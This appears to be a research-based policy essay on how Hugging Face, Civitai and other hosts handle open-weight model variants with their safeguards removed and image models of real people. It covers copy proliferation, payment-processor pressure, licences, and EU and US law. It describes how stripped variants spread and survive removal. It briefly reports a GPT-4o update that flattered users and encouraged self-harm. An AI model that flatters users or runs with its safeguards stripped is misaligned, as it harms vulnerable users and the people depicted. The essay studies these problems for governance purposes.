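Lin and colleagues found that Hugging Face doesn't screen uploads in advance for model variants with their safeguards removed, and that its moderators rely on user reports. They regard these uploads as breaches of the site's content policy. Hugging Face apparently reads the policy more narrowly, since in late 2026 it was still hosting thousands of variants openly tagged as stripped of their safeguards.

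The most common visible response is the label "Not For All Audiences", which 1,916 of the 11,598 models (16.5%) carried. Lin and colleagues treat this label as evidence of moderation, but makers can add it themselves, and people can still download a labelled model. The 16.5% is therefore a poor measure of how many models Hugging Face's staff had reviewed, and it doesn't measure how many they had removed.

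Relying on reports works best when the people who see a bad upload object to it, as they often do on Wikipedia or Reddit. People who find a model with its safeguards removed were generally looking for one, so they have little reason to report it. A woman whose face was used to train an image generator has good reason to complain, but she may never learn that the model exists.

Users may not recognise a model that breaks the rules. Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, traced copies of image models listed on an archive site and found many of the files in 942 Hugging Face repositories, the folders where users store models. About 80% of these repositories had no description or an empty one, and only 11.7% carried the "Not For All Audiences" label. To find out what a file was for, a moderator would have to download it and generate images with it, or trace it back to its original page.

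### How copies outlast a removal

Even if a user reports a variant and Hugging Face deletes it, other people may already have copied it. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* found an average of 2.4 compressed copies for each original. Only 24% of the people who made originals also published compressed copies, so deleting the maker's account would leave most of the copies in place.

Copying is much more concentrated than publishing originals. At least 1,055 accounts published originals, but three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies, which seems to make those three obvious targets for intervention. One of them had published more than 26,000 models, of which only 364 were variants with safeguards removed, so banning it would mostly remove ordinary models. Hugging Face could instead delete the 364 and leave the rest.

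Another of the three accounts, which had published 936 copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after the researchers collected their data. According to the report, further copies of these models remain elsewhere, but it doesn't specify how many, or whether Hugging Face or the account's owner took the models down. The original models could also still be available for someone else to compress, just as other converters took over when TheBloke stopped.

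Removals could still make these models much harder to find. Sokhansanj found that the 20 most popular providers of models with safeguards removed accounted for nearly 86% of downloads. If Hugging Face removed those providers, determined users would look elsewhere, but many casual users might not.

Users can fairly easily look for models on hosts other than Hugging Face. Lin and colleagues found 3,826 of the models they studied, a third of the total, on at least one of five other hosts, which had copied them from Hugging Face to enlarge their own collections. Many software developers also use other sources. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* reports that among 1,643 software projects built on model variants with their safeguards removed, 43% mentioned one popular alternative service in their instructions and 14% mentioned direct downloads from Hugging Face.

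Image models spread in the same way. By May 2026 Wang, Xu and Lin had found, across eight hosts, 23,947 entries offering something that at least one host's rules forbid or restrict. They counted versions and copies separately and included many models that their own host allows. For example, 73% of the entries involved sexualised poses, which only three of the seven hosts with published rules restrict. About 41% of the entries were copies that one host had taken from another.

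The archive site provides the clearest example of failed removal. It publishes no content rules and lists models from many hosts. Wang, Xu and Lin found 997 entries there for models that Civitai had already taken down, all still accessible. The archive keeps many of its files on Hugging Face, so Hugging Face may be hosting models that Civitai has deleted.

Wang, Xu and Lin propose that hosts share lists of removed models, identified by a digital fingerprint of each file. This would easily catch exact copies. But a compressed copy has a different fingerprint, so hosts would also need to record which model each copy came from. They would also have to agree on common rules, or one host's ban on sexualised poses would apply on all of them.

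Four makers who were breaking some hosts' rules used other hosts' rules to protect their models from copying. They added 107 politically sensitive Chinese phrases to the descriptions of 12 models. This helped them find unauthorised copies through web searches, and could also lead stricter hosts to remove any copy that included the phrases.

### Image models of real people

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, found 34,439 models on Civitai with the tag "Celebrity", which users had downloaded 14.9 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. In a smaller set from Civitai and Hugging Face that they examined by hand, 96% of the 2,083 models of real people depicted women. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, used Civitai's own flag for real people and found almost the same number, 33,804 adapters, or 15% of all adapters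 on the site.

"Celebrity" was a loose term. More than 1,000 of the models had tags linking the person to Instagram, and one person depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers there. About 14.5% of the models had the tag "sexy", and very few had openly pornographic tags. The tags don't show how people used the models, because Civitai banned sexual images of real people on its own pages, so makers had good reason not to advertise that use.

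The summary of *Deepfakes on Demand* states that these models broke the hosts' terms of service, but its detailed analysis qualifies that claim. Hugging Face banned content published without the consent of the people it represented, yet Hawkins and colleagues found almost 200 of these models on the site. None of the model pages they examined mentioned consent. Civitai's rules covered the images people posted, not what a model could produce after someone downloaded it. A maker could upload a model of an actress with a fully clothed sample picture and stay within the wording of the rules, if not their intent.

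Civitai's design also encouraged these models. Wagner and Cetinic describe a leaderboard for creators of celebrity models, and users could tip creators in the site's own currency. Tips for models of real people totaled only about $1,500, so for most creators the reward was probably recognition. The users who voted, tipped and uploaded were not pressing for stricter rules. The share of images on Civitai that its system rated as unsuitable for general audiences rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. The rating software tends to rate images of women too severely, but that alone wouldn't explain such a large rise.

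Civitai more actively enforced its rule against models designed to produce child sexual abuse material. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload such models and removing five to ten models a month. Hawkins and colleagues found no models on the site meant for photorealistic images of minors. In 2026, however, Wang, Xu and Lin put 1,105 entries across eight hosts in a category for minors in sexual contexts. The two findings don't contradict each other, because the category wasn't limited to photorealistic images and an AI model assigned it from the entries' descriptions. The findings suggest that a host can enforce a rule fairly well when it checks uploads instead of waiting for reports.

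### Civitai's ban and the role of payment companies

In April 2025, Civitai banned depictions of incest, self-harm and some fetishes. It also made content showing real people harder to find and stopped people from earning money with it. Civitai acted after pressure from payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. Even so, 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reports that from 23 May users could no longer buy the site's currency or start memberships by credit card.

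That month Civitai banned all models designed to depict real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the company cited payment processors and new laws in the United States and Europe. Wagner and Cetinic note that Civitai presented the ban mainly as legal compliance in its announcement and said little about ethics.

Payment companies helped end, within weeks, a practice that Civitai had tolerated for two and a half years despite repeated press coverage. They could do this because, unlike any group of users, they controlled the site's income. It is impossible to say how much they achieved alone, because the main US law on sexual deepfakes took effect the same week card payments stopped.

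Pressure from payment companies is also blunt. The April rules covered some drawn and written fantasies as well as images that harm real people. A payment company answers to its banks and shareholders, and neither a model's users nor the people it depicts can vote on the company's decisions. A community that built a model for sexual health advice could face the same pressure and have nobody to appeal to.

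404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, whose rules already forbade such content. That is about 15% of the number that had been on Civitai. The other 85% may still exist, since people could keep copies on their own computers or share them privately.

Other makers moved to Tensor.Art, a rival image site. By July 2025 it had also announced restrictions on depicting celebrities and, like Civitai, cited payment processors. Civitai's ban covered only its own site, but payment companies could put pressure on both hosts. They have less influence over hosts that take little money by card. They could presumably also put pressure on businesses that run models for customers. Wang, Xu and Lin found 3,930 of their entries available through two such services.

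Wang, Xu and Lin describe a mass move to the archive site on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai's first set of new rules, but this may overstate the migration. Everything on the archive is a copy from another host, so the surge could equally be one large import by its operators. The number of new rule-breaking entries on Civitai fell only from 451 in April to 446 in May.

A year after the ban, the same researchers found only 935 entries depicting real people across all eight hosts, a tiny fraction of the earlier total on Civitai alone. Some of the drop is probably real, because rule-breaking models are harder to advertise. But their keyword search found just 621 rule-breaking entries of any kind on Hugging Face, where journalists had counted over 5,000 models of real people, so it evidently misses most models whose purpose isn't stated. Nobody has measured whether people make fewer sexual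 deepfakes because of the ban.

### Licences that nobody enforces

A developer can also try to control variants through the model's licence. Many people who publish variants drop its restrictions, and the terms that remain often have little effect. Lin and colleagues identified 52 commercial web services that ran on a total of 98 models without safeguards. The licences of 25 of these models prohibited commercial use, yet 25 of the services used at least one of them.

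Many licences contain nothing to enforce. Chae and colleagues found that 61% of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face had permissive licences, which let people use a model for almost any purpose. Some developers publish a separate acceptable-use policy, but it may not bind anyone. Alibaba has one for Qwen, but it releases most Qwen models under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, and the model pages don't mention the policy. American courts have generally been sceptical of terms that users never agreed to and could read only by following a link.

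The legal basis for these licences is also uncertain. Most rest on copyright, which protects works by human authors, and no court has settled whether a model's weights qualify. Even if a licence is enforceable, a developer usually can't see what people do with a model on their own machines.

A volunteer project would be in a weaker position, since it is unlikely to have lawyers. Suppose a religious community publishes its bereavement model on condition that nobody uses it for fundraising. If a company ignored the condition, the community could probably do little except name the company in public or complain to the host. Hosts could easily help with one common breach, which is publishing a variant under a looser licence than its parent model's. If the maker names the parent, the host already has the information to detect the mismatch and could automatically ask the maker to correct the licence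 before publication.

### What the law requires of fine-tuners and hosts

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy, among other duties. Under European Commission guidelines issued in July 2025, anyone who modifies such a model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Fixed thresholds apply when the original figure is unknown. The new provider's duties cover only the modification.

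A rough calculation shows how far volunteers are from this limit. A common estimate of the arithmetic needed for training is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta used roughly 7.2 × 10²³ operations to train the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, so the one-third limit is 2.4 × 10²³. If a community fine-tunes the model once on 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each (5 million tokens), it uses about 2.4 × 10¹⁷ operations, a millionth of the limit. Even the Allen Institute's own fine-tuning of its large Olmo 3 model would fall well below the one-third limit.

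Almost no volunteers will therefore have a provider's duties, which helps small projects that couldn't handle the paperwork. But the test depends only on the amount of computing, so someone who removes a model's safeguards can also stay far below the limit. Other laws still apply to them, and a group that offers its variant as a public chatbot has separate duties, such as telling users that they are talking to an AI.

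Hosts also have legal duties. The EU's Digital Services Act requires them to let people report illegal content and to deal with those reports, but it doesn't make them check every upload. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026, the act has also required sites that host users' content to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies.

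The removal rule in the American law is about images. If someone publishes a model that generates images of a woman, along with a sexual sample picture, she can have the picture removed. But nothing in the rule clearly requires the host to delete the model, which could produce thousands more such pictures.

A newer rule in the EU's AI Act bans "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes. It has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. Wagner and Cetinic list an adapter whose name advertised nudification among the 30 most downloaded on Civitai in January 2025, with about 363,000 downloads. Authorities have had only days to apply the ban, and it is not yet clear whether it covers an adapter like that, because an adapter works only with a full model and the software to run it.

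### Legitimate uses and corrections that look like violations

People also have legitimate reasons to want a model that refuses less. A security tester may need to know how an attack works, a nurse may ask about fatal doses, and a novelist may want help writing a convincing murderer. Lin and colleagues found 1,390 models built for fields such as coding, medicine and cybersecurity, where ordinary models are especially likely to refuse. Some of these models could help criminals as easily as they help professionals.

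Nobody knows how common each of these uses is. As WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* points out, such models run on users' own machines, where outsiders can't observe them. Public software projects give a partial view. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* classifies 25% of 1,643 projects as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. The largest group, 37%, were general chatbots, and 16% were tools for processing documents. Lin and colleagues examined 229 similar projects by hand and judged 14 (6%) malicious, all of them for sexual role-play or storytelling. The results depend heavily on how researchers define "malicious", and criminals may not publish their software.

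Lin and colleagues' list of "uncensored" models includes R1 1776, Perplexity's retrained version of DeepSeek's R1, which had the second-highest number of likes. If Hugging Face had deleted every model on the list, it would have removed the best-known attempt to correct a developer's political slant.

That attempt was possible only because DeepSeek had released the weights. Casper and colleagues list independent research and the decentralisation of power among the main benefits of open-weight models, and note that R1 let outside researchers study a model close to the most advanced. But a developer cannot recall a flawed model once people have downloaded its weights. When OpenAI found in April 2025 that an update to GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, it restored the previous version. It could not do the same for everyone using gpt-oss, its open-weight model, because they would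 still have their copies.

A host that wants to protect corrections and restrict dangerous variants would have to test separately whether a variant discusses Taiwan and whether it explains how to poison someone, because neither the word "uncensored" nor a model's overall refusal rate distinguishes the two. Testing every upload this way would be expensive, but a host could start with the few accounts that get most of the downloads. It could also ask makers which refusals they meant to remove, and give less prominence to variants whose makers don't answer.

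The host would still have to decide which refusals are safeguards and which are censorship. Hosts in different countries would probably agree about refusals to help make poison, but would be less likely to agree about refusals to discuss Taiwan. A Chinese host could remove R1 1776 under the same kind of rule that an American host uses against a model built for fraud.
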